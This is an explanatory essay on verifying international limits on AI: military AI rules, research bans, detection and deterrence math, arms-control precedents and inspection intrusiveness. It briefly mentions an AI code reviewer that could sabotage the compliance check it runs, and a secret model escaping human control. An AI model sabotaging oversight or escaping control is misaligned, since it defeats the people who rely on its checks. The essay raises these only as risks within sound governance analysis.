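Military use is the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort, but they expect five years to be enough to make rules on data center computing verifiable. Inspectors can surround a data center with equipment because it stays in one place, whereas a drone moves around and may be out of contact. Almost any detail of a drone's design could also help an enemy defeat it.

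A state could let inspectors examine the hardware to confirm that the AI has no means of firing the weapon. But the inspectors would also learn other things about the design, and a remote computer could still send the order to fire. Even then, the rule would have some effect, because the weapon would depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. A state could also show that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy, with a similar loss of secrecy.

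Rules about how the AI behaves are harder to verify. The state has to prove that its model follows the rules and that the weapon runs that model. Even then, a software update could replace the model the day after the inspection. One idea is a chip that encrypts the model with a key unique to the device and can later report the model's fingerprint, even from wreckage. Harack and colleagues know of no such chip and think developing one might take several years, if it is possible at all.

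Rules about how soldiers use the weapon are the hardest to check. Bessent said Trump and Xi made one such promise in November, to keep humans involved in military decisions. A weapon could log its actions and transmit cryptographic commitments to the logs, and the state could open the logs to a neutral body after the fighting ended. This needs no speculative technology, but the logs might be too large to store on the weapon, and the neutral body would have to apply legal standards that are difficult to turn into a computer check. The prospect of a review might deter some abuses even if it came years later, but rivals may not trust a system that lets a state delay its proof for so long. For now, states generally apply their own interpretations of the rules to their own weapons, and other governments can see very little of the process.

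## Must research and algorithms be covered too?

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability. Governments can respond by lowering the compute threshold, but this works only until the forbidden runs fit on clusters too small to monitor. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some research too if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

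A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips. Researchers read, think, write code and run experiments, and only the experiments need much equipment. So how easily a verifier could detect forbidden research depends largely on how much computing its experiments need.

### How much computing a new idea needs

Developing better algorithms often takes very little computing power. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. Some would also be legal under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

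The figure comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 pretraining innovations that the two models used. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's.

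The hardware evidence behind "half" is limited. Barnett's table gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 13 of those used less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Some of the most demanding innovations have no hardware listed. Six of these used more than 10²³ FLOP, which would take eight H100s between one and four years at 40 percent of peak speed.

The totals are more convincing. Eighteen of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about four days. But some of these 18 still needed a lot of hardware. Testing a method for splitting a model across many chips takes almost no arithmetic, but it requires the chips, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

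Published papers also leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing, so the researchers used more compute than Barnett could count, though people with few chips would probably use less. Barnett also found that the capacity of the hardware used to develop new ideas was roughly doubling each year, and projected a median of about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But a state could probably hide a cluster of that size too.

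Finding out whether an idea matters takes more compute than coming up with it. Scher cites engineers who say that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Other ideas turn out to matter more at large scale than at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. A hidden team with eight chips could therefore invent something as important as the transformer without learning how important it was. To find out, or to benefit fully, the team would need a large cluster, which inspectors have a better chance of watching.

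### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher examines how governments could verify a ban on research, but does not try to settle which research an agreement should forbid. The study considers three kinds of violator. One is a secret state project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data centers. Another is an established company that inspectors already know and that generally obeys the law. The last is a rogue academic or small group, which would probably make slow progress unless it found a new approach to AI.

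The study lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Monitor declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registration of research plans |
| Check how declared chips are used | 5 | Reviewing training code for new methods, screening what models write |
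| Keep dangerous tools from spreading | 3 | Securing algorithms, data and models that can do AI research |

Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, and notes that five of them are not verification in the usual sense. In one of the five, national leaders publicly declare that taking part in forbidden research is a serious offense, even under orders.

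**Whistleblowers** rank first among ways to detect covert projects. Scher suggests following the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could add asylum for informants and their families. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might punish whistleblowers or block or alter their messages. Employees may also not know that anything is wrong if their work looks ordinary and only the company's declaration is false. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors show employees the relevant declarations and ask whether they match the work. The parties could also agree in advance on what a whistleblower may reveal, such as a general description of the violation but not copies of code or models.

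**Interviews** let inspectors question researchers who have not come forward. Scher suggests that the researcher's home state might observe, to prevent inspector misconduct, but an official in the room would discourage a nervous witness from talking. Scher and Thiergart propose holding the interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety, which seems wiser if the government itself is the suspect. They rate interviews and whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year.

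A program can stay secret even with a very large staff. *Restricting dangerous research* reports that the Soviet Union secretly kept up a weapons program for two decades after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, with tens of thousands of workers at dozens of facilities. That convention has no verification system, so the case is weak evidence of how well rewards and asylum for whistleblowers would work.

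**Resident auditors** would work full time inside the organizations most likely to do forbidden research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor can notice things that are not written down, such as a team that stops discussing its work. But a few auditors cannot read all the code that a large AI company produces.

**Automated code review** would give that job to an AI system, which would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and tell inspectors only whether anything looked forbidden, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would rarely need to see the code themselves. The verifier would have to check that the company submitted everything, perhaps by comparing the reviewed code with what ran on monitored chips. The verifier would also have to trust the AI reviewer, which might lack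 the skill, be tricked or sabotage the check.

**Registration** requires researchers to submit their plans before they start, as they already do for clinical trials. A dishonest researcher would leave the forbidden project out. Scher thinks registration would mainly help by preventing accidental violations and making it hard for anyone who bypassed the process to claim they had misunderstood the rules. Reviewers would still struggle to predict where a project might lead.

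These last three mechanisms suit known companies and would do little against a secret state project. Reviewing the code of large training runs could help, because a hidden team that found a better algorithm would want to use it on a big cluster, and most big clusters would be monitored. If inspectors there rejected any important method that was not already known, the team could use its discovery only on hidden chips.

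### The cost to researchers

Some of the mechanisms Scher includes are harsh, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure workplaces that ban personal phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

In the United States, a ban on publishing research would also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too. Courts would treat an order against publication as a "classic prior restraint", a government act that stops speech before it happens. To justify one, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

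The closest precedent is a 1979 case in which a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published related material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, but has no comparable evidence for AI. They think a licensing system for models would be easier to defend if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review.

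How much a ban would hinder beneficial work depends on its wording. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. It restricts training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or greatly cut the compute needed to develop them. Another version, Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, also restricts methods that only make frontier models more efficient to use, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Under that wording, a method that made a frontier model cheaper for hospitals to use could need approval or be illegal.

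A broad ban on AI research could block the safety work it is meant to allow time for. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that the main reason to slow AI down is to gain time for research on making it safe, including experiments on real AI systems. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, also worries that international restraint would concentrate power in whoever controlled the permitted research.

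Scher suggests that automated reviews could protect privacy by involving a human only when needed. The number of people to monitor may also be fairly small. The study estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, based partly on a count by Scher and colleagues. They found 2,708 contributors named in the publications for six major models and raised the total to about 5,000 to account for companies that don't publish such lists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

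The smaller numbers make interviews practical and mean most programmers could be left alone. Monitoring would be just as severe for the people still covered. The smaller numbers also leave out obscure academics with new approaches, whom an agreement could cover only by monitoring a much larger group.

### When AI systems do the research

AI agents already do much of the work at leading companies, and Scher expects this to make verification easier in some ways and harder in others. Monitoring agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Agents that run on declared chips can leave complete transcripts, and an automated classifier could search all of them for forbidden research. Companies already use similar classifiers to detect other kinds of misuse.

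Automating AI research would make it easier to hide at a secret site. A government would no longer have to recruit well-known scientists, whose disappearance foreign intelligence might notice, and there would be fewer people who could be interviewed or blow the whistle. Scher notes that covert AI research currently needs both experts and chips, but that a sufficiently capable model would replace the experts, leaving only the chips to find. Secret data centers are already the hardest problem for a verifier, so automation probably makes a research ban harder to verify overall.

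One response is to stop developers from training models that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of an agreement that limits computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and caps scores on tests of AI research. Such limits might have worked well a few years ago, but they would not remove the research models that companies already have. A low test score also cannot prove that a new model is unable to do AI research.

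### Leaving research free

Governments could instead leave research alone and keep lowering the compute threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty whose main provision bans developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Such a treaty would avoid most of the objections about speech and privacy, at least until the threshold fell so low that inspectors had to examine small computers.

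How long verification stays reliable depends on how fast research reduces the compute needed for a dangerous ability. Suppose the ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and verification becomes unreliable once the requirement falls to 10²⁴, which 1,000 H100s can supply in a month. Governments have two years if the requirement falls tenfold a year, and about four if it falls threefold.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 percent would turn the two years into 20. That is surely too optimistic, because the guess is speculative and AI systems could replace many of the people who quit. But even halving the rate of progress would turn two years into four, so a ban could be useful without stopping all the research.

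A compute limit might slow research by itself, which would weaken the case for a ban. If the best new algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, developers who cannot make such runs will gain little from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this in which AI abilities eventually stop improving once compute stops growing. But it adds that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a limit, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs. Barnett's 2025 study concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

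Leaving research unrestricted is therefore reasonable for an agreement meant to last a year or two, but risky for a halt meant to last ten. A compromise would allow research and publication but have inspectors keep new methods out of large training runs. That would protect academic freedom and keep violators from using most big clusters. But anyone with a hidden cluster could still read about the latest methods and use them.

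## How certain must the verifier be?

Harack and colleagues note that perfect certainty was never practical in arms agreements, and that even the INF Treaty, which achieved fairly high certainty, took years of negotiation over one narrow class of weapons. Governments therefore have to decide how much doubt they can accept. If inspectors estimate that they would catch a certain violation 80 percent of the time, governments, not the inspectors, have to judge whether that is enough.

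People also start with different suspicions. Suppose inspectors who would catch a violation 80 percent of the time find nothing. A senator who had thought there was a 10 percent chance of cheating should now put it at about 2 percent, while one who had thought the chance was 50 percent should still put it at about 17 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same inspection. According to the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, disagreements about verification also often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all.

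### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. An article in War on the Rocks that draws lessons for AI calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

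The number of inspections the United States wanted had already fallen a good deal. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that U.S. officials first wanted 20, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later treated 8 to 10 as sufficient to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File*, the government's arms control director says that the policy was 10 but that 6 would be acceptable.

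If 20 inspections covered a fifth of the tremors, there were about 100 a year. The table shows the chance that inspectors who chose tremors at random would find at least one secret test.

| Inspections a year | If there was one secret test | If there were ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 percent | 90 percent |
| 7 | 7 percent | 53 percent |
| 3 | 3 percent | 27 percent |

Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors and done better. Still, neither three nor seven inspections would have reliably caught a single test, though either would have made a long series of tests risky. It is hard to see why 53 percent would be tolerable but not 27 percent.

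The two sides also misunderstood each other. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials believed after two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, that the American negotiator had offered two to four inspections. The negotiator insisted that the offer was eight to ten. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections that Moscow had accepted. The three governments then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because that ban required no inspections. Underground tests remained legal and became routine.

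### "Adequate" and "effective"

In the 1970s American officials defended the SALT agreements on long-range missiles as "adequately" verifiable by satellites and other national technical means. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, which defends this approach, notes that SALT also barred each side from concealing forbidden activities or interfering with the other's monitoring. It argues that these terms together gave grounds for confidence that significant violations would be detected.

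Critics thought this was complacent. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, objects to the assumption that secret violations would bring too little advantage to matter. It cites a new Soviet missile and a missile-tracking radar as significant violations. The radar clearly broke the treaty on missile defenses, but it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. So people could agree that a breach had occurred and still disagree about whether it was significant.

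The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification instead. The usual test, often credited to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, is that the verifier must detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, which the deputy director of central intelligence gave while the Senate was considering the INF Treaty, describes the standard similarly.

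"Effective" verification did not require certainty, either. According to the news report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Nitze told senators that no regime could guarantee that the Soviet Union had no hidden missiles. But a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky, and it would become less reliable every year because the Soviets could not flight-test it. Both standards tolerated small violations. In practice, they differed in the evidence available, because the INF Treaty gave inspectors access to missile sites and SALT did not.

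Nitze's point about reliability does not apply to AI, because a state can test a hidden model in the building where it trained the model, and the weights don't decay. Each of the two parts of the test still applies, so negotiators would have to define a significant violation and decide how soon they need to know about it.

### Significant quantities

The IAEA has quantified both parts. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's safeguards glossary also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, and the agency uses these times to decide how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. The estimates assume that the state has already built and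 tested everything else it needs.

These numbers are planning goals. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that advisers proposed them in 1977, along with a detection probability and a false-alarm probability, as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

An AI agreement could define a significant quantity as the compute needed to train a dangerous model, say 10²⁶ FLOP. The time available for detection then depends on how much progress the violator has already made. The last two columns below are rough counterparts to the IAEA's estimates and assume that chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed.

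| Nuclear material | Time to make bomb parts | AI counterpart | Time to get a working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7 to 10 days | Stolen or hidden weights of a finished model | Hours or days |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | A data center with 100,000 H100s | About 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | A data center with 10,000 H100s | About 10 months |

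Given these numbers, inspectors would need to check the largest data centers at least monthly and have some continuous safeguard on finished weights.

Another candidate for a significant quantity is a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for undeclared sites to work. But that threshold is based on what a verifier can find. Negotiators should first decide what would be dangerous, then ask whether anyone can detect it.

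The larger problem is that 8 kilograms of plutonium will be just as dangerous in ten years, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If it falls tenfold in a year, the data center with 10,000 H100s will need one month instead of ten to reach that ability, and inspectors who visit twice a year will arrive too late.

If states keep adding chips during a pause, the verifier also has less time to detect cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which has stopped. If it resumes after complying for a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because its computing power has kept growing. A verifier who takes ten months to notice would be in time at the start and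 too late a year later. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, but the trend seems right for any pause that lets states keep adding chips, so the agreement would have to require faster detection each year.

### How many chips to check

A verifier does not have to examine every chip. If an operator misuses a share f of its chips and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one misused chip is

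1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

As with recorded answers, if 1 percent of items violate the agreement, a verifier who checks 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1 percent do, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. In general, the verifier needs about 3/f checks for 95 percent confidence, where f is the fraction of items in violation.

The size of the fleet matters only because it changes f, the fraction of chips that are misused. Suppose the verifier wants to detect the misuse of 10,000 chips. In a fleet of one million, those chips are 1 percent of the total, so 300 checks are enough. In a fleet of five million, they are 0.2 percent, and the verifier needs 1,500 checks.

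This formula assumes that every check works. If a check recognizes misuse only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many checks. The formula also assumes that the operator cannot stop the forbidden work when the inspectors arrive, and that the verifier has a complete list of chips to sample from, since sampling cannot find a chip that isn't on the list.

Inspectors also visit buildings, which is slower than sampling chips from a database. If the violation is at one of 500 sites and inspectors visit 50 random sites a month, they have a 10 percent chance of visiting the right one each month. Over ten months the chance rises to 65 percent. That might be acceptable for a ten-month training run, but a 10 percent chance is poor for a one-month run. Ansari considers physical inspections ready to use today, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The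 strictest auditing that Ansari reviews combines surprise visits with continuous monitoring for deception, and it is not yet feasible.

### How much detection deters

Catching most violations is a higher standard than deterring them. Suppose a violation is worth G to a state if it succeeds and costs L if the verifier catches it, with both measured against compliance. If the detection probability is p, the state can expect

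(1 − p)G − pL.

Cheating does not pay if this is negative, which happens when

p > G/(G + L).

If the penalty is three times the gain (L = 3G), a detection probability above 25 percent is enough. If the penalty is only a quarter of the gain (L = G/4), the probability has to exceed 80 percent. A government that wants to rely on weak verification therefore needs strong penalties.

The formula assumes that a state loses its gain when it is caught. If the verifier finds out too late and the state keeps its forbidden model, p has to exceed G/L. G/L is 33 percent in the first case. In the second case it is 400 percent, so even certain detection would not deter the state. The phrase "in time to respond" is therefore an important part of Nitze's test.

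Gan's model gives a similar result. In its example, a successful breakout is worth 0.7 more than compliance to the country that cheats, and getting caught in time is worth 1.5 less, so the detection probability has to be 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent, to deter cheating. Monitoring this weak would take 31 months on average to find a violation. Gan stresses that a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The calculation also depends on the cheater knowing the odds and caring about them, so it would not apply to a leader who is sure that nobody will find the site.

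### False alarms

A more sensitive test catches more violations but also wrongly flags more honest operators. Suppose a verifier checks 500 sites every month with a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. That produces about five false alarms a month, or 60 a year, and fewer than one month in a hundred would have none. If one site is cheating and the test catches it 90 percent of the time, only about 15 percent of that month's alarms are real.

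Today's equipment may be far from achieving even a 1 percent false-alarm rate. At the rate in Kimpson's test of a power monitor, monitoring a single chip would produce about 80 false alarms a month, although that rate is based on only one alarm.

A second test would cut 60 false alarms a year to fewer than one if its errors were unrelated to those of the first and the verifier acted only when both raised an alarm. But if each test catches 90 percent of violations, requiring both alarms would catch only 81 percent. And if both tests react to the same harmless thing, such as an unusual program, the second removes no false alarms.

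False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If the penalty is three times the gain from cheating, and an honest state faces a 10 percent chance of wrongful punishment, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 25 to about 33 percent. Much therefore depends on how the parties handle ambiguous findings before declaring a breach.

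### The weakest subgoal

Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose a verifier catches a false declaration, a forbidden declared use or an undeclared use of known chips 95 percent of the time, but finds a hidden cluster only 30 percent of the time. A violator who knows this will build a hidden cluster, so the regime's detection probability is about 30 percent, even if better equipment in known data centers raises the 95 percent to 99.

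Baker and colleagues give two qualifications. A violator might accept a greater risk of detection if the safest route is too expensive, as a hidden data center may well be. It might also exploit a loophole by combining small violations, and the combined chance of detection could be higher or lower than 30 percent.

Doubts about separate subgoals also add up. Baker and colleagues mention that a verifier might settle for 90 percent confidence. A verifier who is 90 percent sure of each of the four subgoals is only about 66 percent sure that all four hold if the doubts are unrelated, and could be as little as 60 percent sure if they are related. Negotiators who agree on "90 percent" need to say whether it applies to each subgoal or to all four together.

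### Six layers

To strengthen the weak points, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other analog sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence. If all six were fully built, a violator would have to get past every one.

If each layer misses half of all violations, and their failures are independent, the chance that all six miss one is

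0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 percent.

Six mediocre layers achieve that result only if they fail independently. If there is a 20 percent chance that a common cause defeats every layer at once, the chance of missing a violation rises to about 21 percent, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 20 percent.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems right for some pairs and doubtful for others. A flaw in a chip's security features should not affect a whistleblower. But whistleblower programs and interviews both fail if the project has a small and loyal staff. Network taps and power sensors may send their data to the same trusted cluster for analysis, so a state that corrupted the cluster could defeat both. A chip that never entered the registry may have no tap or sensor. The verifier may then have only intelligence and informants for detecting hidden clusters, which is probably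 the weakest subgoal already.

Independent judgment can also help. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each run its own verification effort alongside a joint technical body, which would pass all its data to both. This protects each country against a timid or biased joint body, but not against false data, because all three would see the same readings. The independent data would be what each country's intelligence agencies collect themselves.

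### Perfect checks on 80 percent of the hardware

Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their question about a flawless system that covers 80 percent of a state's hardware has no general answer. But the weakest-subgoal argument shows that 80 percent coverage is very different from an 80 percent chance of detection. If the state knows which chips the system leaves out, it will move the forbidden work to those chips, and if the work fits, the chance of detection is zero. If inspectors could secretly move their equipment at random, a violator who used any given chip would face an 80 percent chance of detection. Random coverage is therefore much more effective than fixed coverage of the same size, although heavy equipment is hard to move in secret.

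Which chips make up the other 20 percent also matters. Old chips scattered among universities would be slow and awkward to combine. A military data center full of new chips would be ideal for a violation, and is also the site a government would most want to exempt.

Limiting the number of uncovered chips would make more sense than limiting their share. A state with five million H100-equivalents could leave 50,000 of them, or 1 percent, uncovered. Those chips would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, which leaves time for other evidence to appear. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, they would need only about two months, so the exemption would have to be smaller.

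### Strict or loose?

The case for a strict standard is that one breach could be irreversible. If a secret project produces a model that escapes human control, or gives one state a lasting military advantage, other states can't reverse this by imposing sanctions. Deterrence is also weak here, because a state that expects a decisive victory will see a very large G in the deterrence formula and may not expect anyone to be able to impose L afterward.

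Strict verification is expensive, though. In Gan's example, cutting a violator's chance of success from 68 percent to 5 percent takes nearly eight times as much monitoring. That would cost each country about 4.5 times what it gains from cooperating, so neither would sign. The most monitoring that both would pay for still leaves a violator with a 51 percent chance of success. Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the values behind these results, and if governments came to believe a catastrophe was likely, they would presumably pay more. But Gan's model counts only resources, and more certainty usually also requires the inspected state to give up some secrecy.

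The case for a looser standard is that partial assurance still deters some violations and gives early warning of others. The War on the Rocks article considers an agreement in which the United States and China tell each other about large training runs without capping them. This is a weaker commitment than a cap, but it makes surprises less damaging. According to the article, it is likely to work best when neither side believes that a short lead would become permanent. A state that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to give warning.

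During the test-ban debate, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, saw some risk in the American position on inspections but thought the risk without a treaty was greater. Some senators insisted on an ironclad system, partly because American data exaggerated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. They ended up with no limit on underground tests. Holding out for more certainty did not produce it, though nobody knows whether Khrushchev would have kept his offer of three inspections if Washington had accepted it.

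If an agreement requires parties to declare large training runs, a detection probability of a third or a half could be worth having, because an undeclared run that goes undetected leaves the parties about where they would have been without the agreement. A halt meant to prevent an irreversible disaster needs a much higher probability, at least for violations big enough to cause one. Governments could start with a loose standard and tighten it later. Harack and colleagues observe that states can adjust many hardware checks to the level of certainty they need, whereas checks that depend on watching people are much harder to expand. But the parties would have to install the equipment before they needed the extra certainty, because taps, sensors and trusted clusters take years to build.

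## How much must the inspected state reveal?

An inspector who enters a data center to count chips may also learn how the operator cools them, how much capacity is idle and whether an intelligence agency rents part of the building. More access makes the verifier more certain, but it also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement, some of which could help a rival in a war.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm and a rival might monitor it. Let τ be the probability that the rival detects cheating. To deter cheating, τ has to reach some minimum, τₘᵢₙ, which is higher when cheating is more tempting. The inspected state can raise τ by opening more of its territory, but the rival then also learns more about its weaknesses. Above some level,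 τₘₐₓ, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal that relies on inspections is therefore possible only if

τₘᵢₙ ≤ τₘₐₓ.

If satellites and spies already provide τₘᵢₙ, the upper limit doesn't matter, because the agreement needs no inspections. The naval treaties between the world wars worked this way. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, and Britain refused to accept inspectors, partly because they would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down.

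Stronger penalties can make up for less access because they lower the detection probability needed for deterrence. Suppose the inspected state can safely allow only enough access to give inspectors a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating. Under the deterrence formula given earlier, a deal is possible if the penalty is three times the gain from cheating, but not if it is a quarter of the gain.

In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, no level of access satisfied both sides. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, inspectors needed to search his palaces and question the Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and the office had concealed the weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this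 as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996. Treating every refusal of access as a breach of an AI agreement could lead to the same mistake, so the agreement should let a state offer other evidence when it has a plausible security reason to keep inspectors out.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then realized that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed giving inspectors access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another instrument used under the treaty, which measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the outwardly identical SS-25. The paper argues that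 AI has no equivalent measurement for whether a system will cause harm. That seems right for predicting what a model might do, but too pessimistic for rules about compute, because chips, electricity and network traffic can be measured.

### Two properties of a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. When an observer can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones (low distinguishability), the verifier needs more access. When armed forces and the civilian economy both use the technology widely (high integration), each inspection risks exposing more unrelated secrets. The paper classifies 24 military technologies by these two properties and compares the resulting agreements.

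| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

The nuclear case is the usual model for AI, but the comparison fails on integration. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a reactor or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, yet they raised no concern about other military secrets.

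Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military AI looks like civilian AI and both will be widespread. NIPP, an American security think tank, similarly objects that AI is a general-purpose capability, so methods designed to count and cap weapons do not suit it (NIPP 2026). These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty could limit military AI specifically. But a limit on the size of training runs applies whatever the model is for, so the verifier has to distinguish large training runs from smaller runs and from inference, not military models from civilian ones.

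AI data centers are moderately distinguishable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), a War on the Rocks article, places them between missiles in fixed silos and biotechnology. They are large buildings that use a lot of power and depend on a concentrated supply chain. But they are also near the top of the scale of integration, because the same cluster may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the military. For rules about large training runs, the harder problem is likely to be keeping the other work in the building confidential.

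Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing the dead zone restrict behavior instead of capabilities. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done, which would make this a poor choice if the damage were irreversible.

### From satellite images to staff

Intrusiveness is only one feature of an inspection system. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research center on nuclear disarmament, scores the verification in 31 arms control agreements on six variables. Depth of access is one, and others include the independence of the inspectors and whether inspections happen automatically or on request. For AI, a rough ranking by depth of access, from least to most intrusive, would look like this:

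| Check | Question it answers | Secrets it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Is there a large data center here? | Few that a rival could not learn anyway |
| Chip counts | Does the state have the chips it declared, and no others at the site? | Total capacity, and the locations of valuable targets |
| Power totals | Were the chips as busy as the declared work requires? | Idle capacity and breakdowns |
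| Workload logs | Which jobs used the chips, and for how long? | The pace of experiments, the names of customers, the way engineers organize training |
| Code and training data | Was the run what the developer declared, and did it use anything prohibited? | Algorithms, trade secrets and personal data |
| Model weights | Does the model have a forbidden ability, and is it the one that evaluators tested? | The finished model, which a thief could run |
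| Staff | Is something missing from the records? | Anything the employees know, including about unrelated projects |

The order depends on the details. A monthly electricity total reveals little, but thousands of power readings a second can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. A company would probably rank its weights as the most sensitive item here, while a general might worry more about the second row. Harack and colleagues note that a military that depends on AI will not want a rival to know where all its chips are. They add that a check gives away no secrets if the rival's spies already know everything it would reveal, though few governments would admit this.

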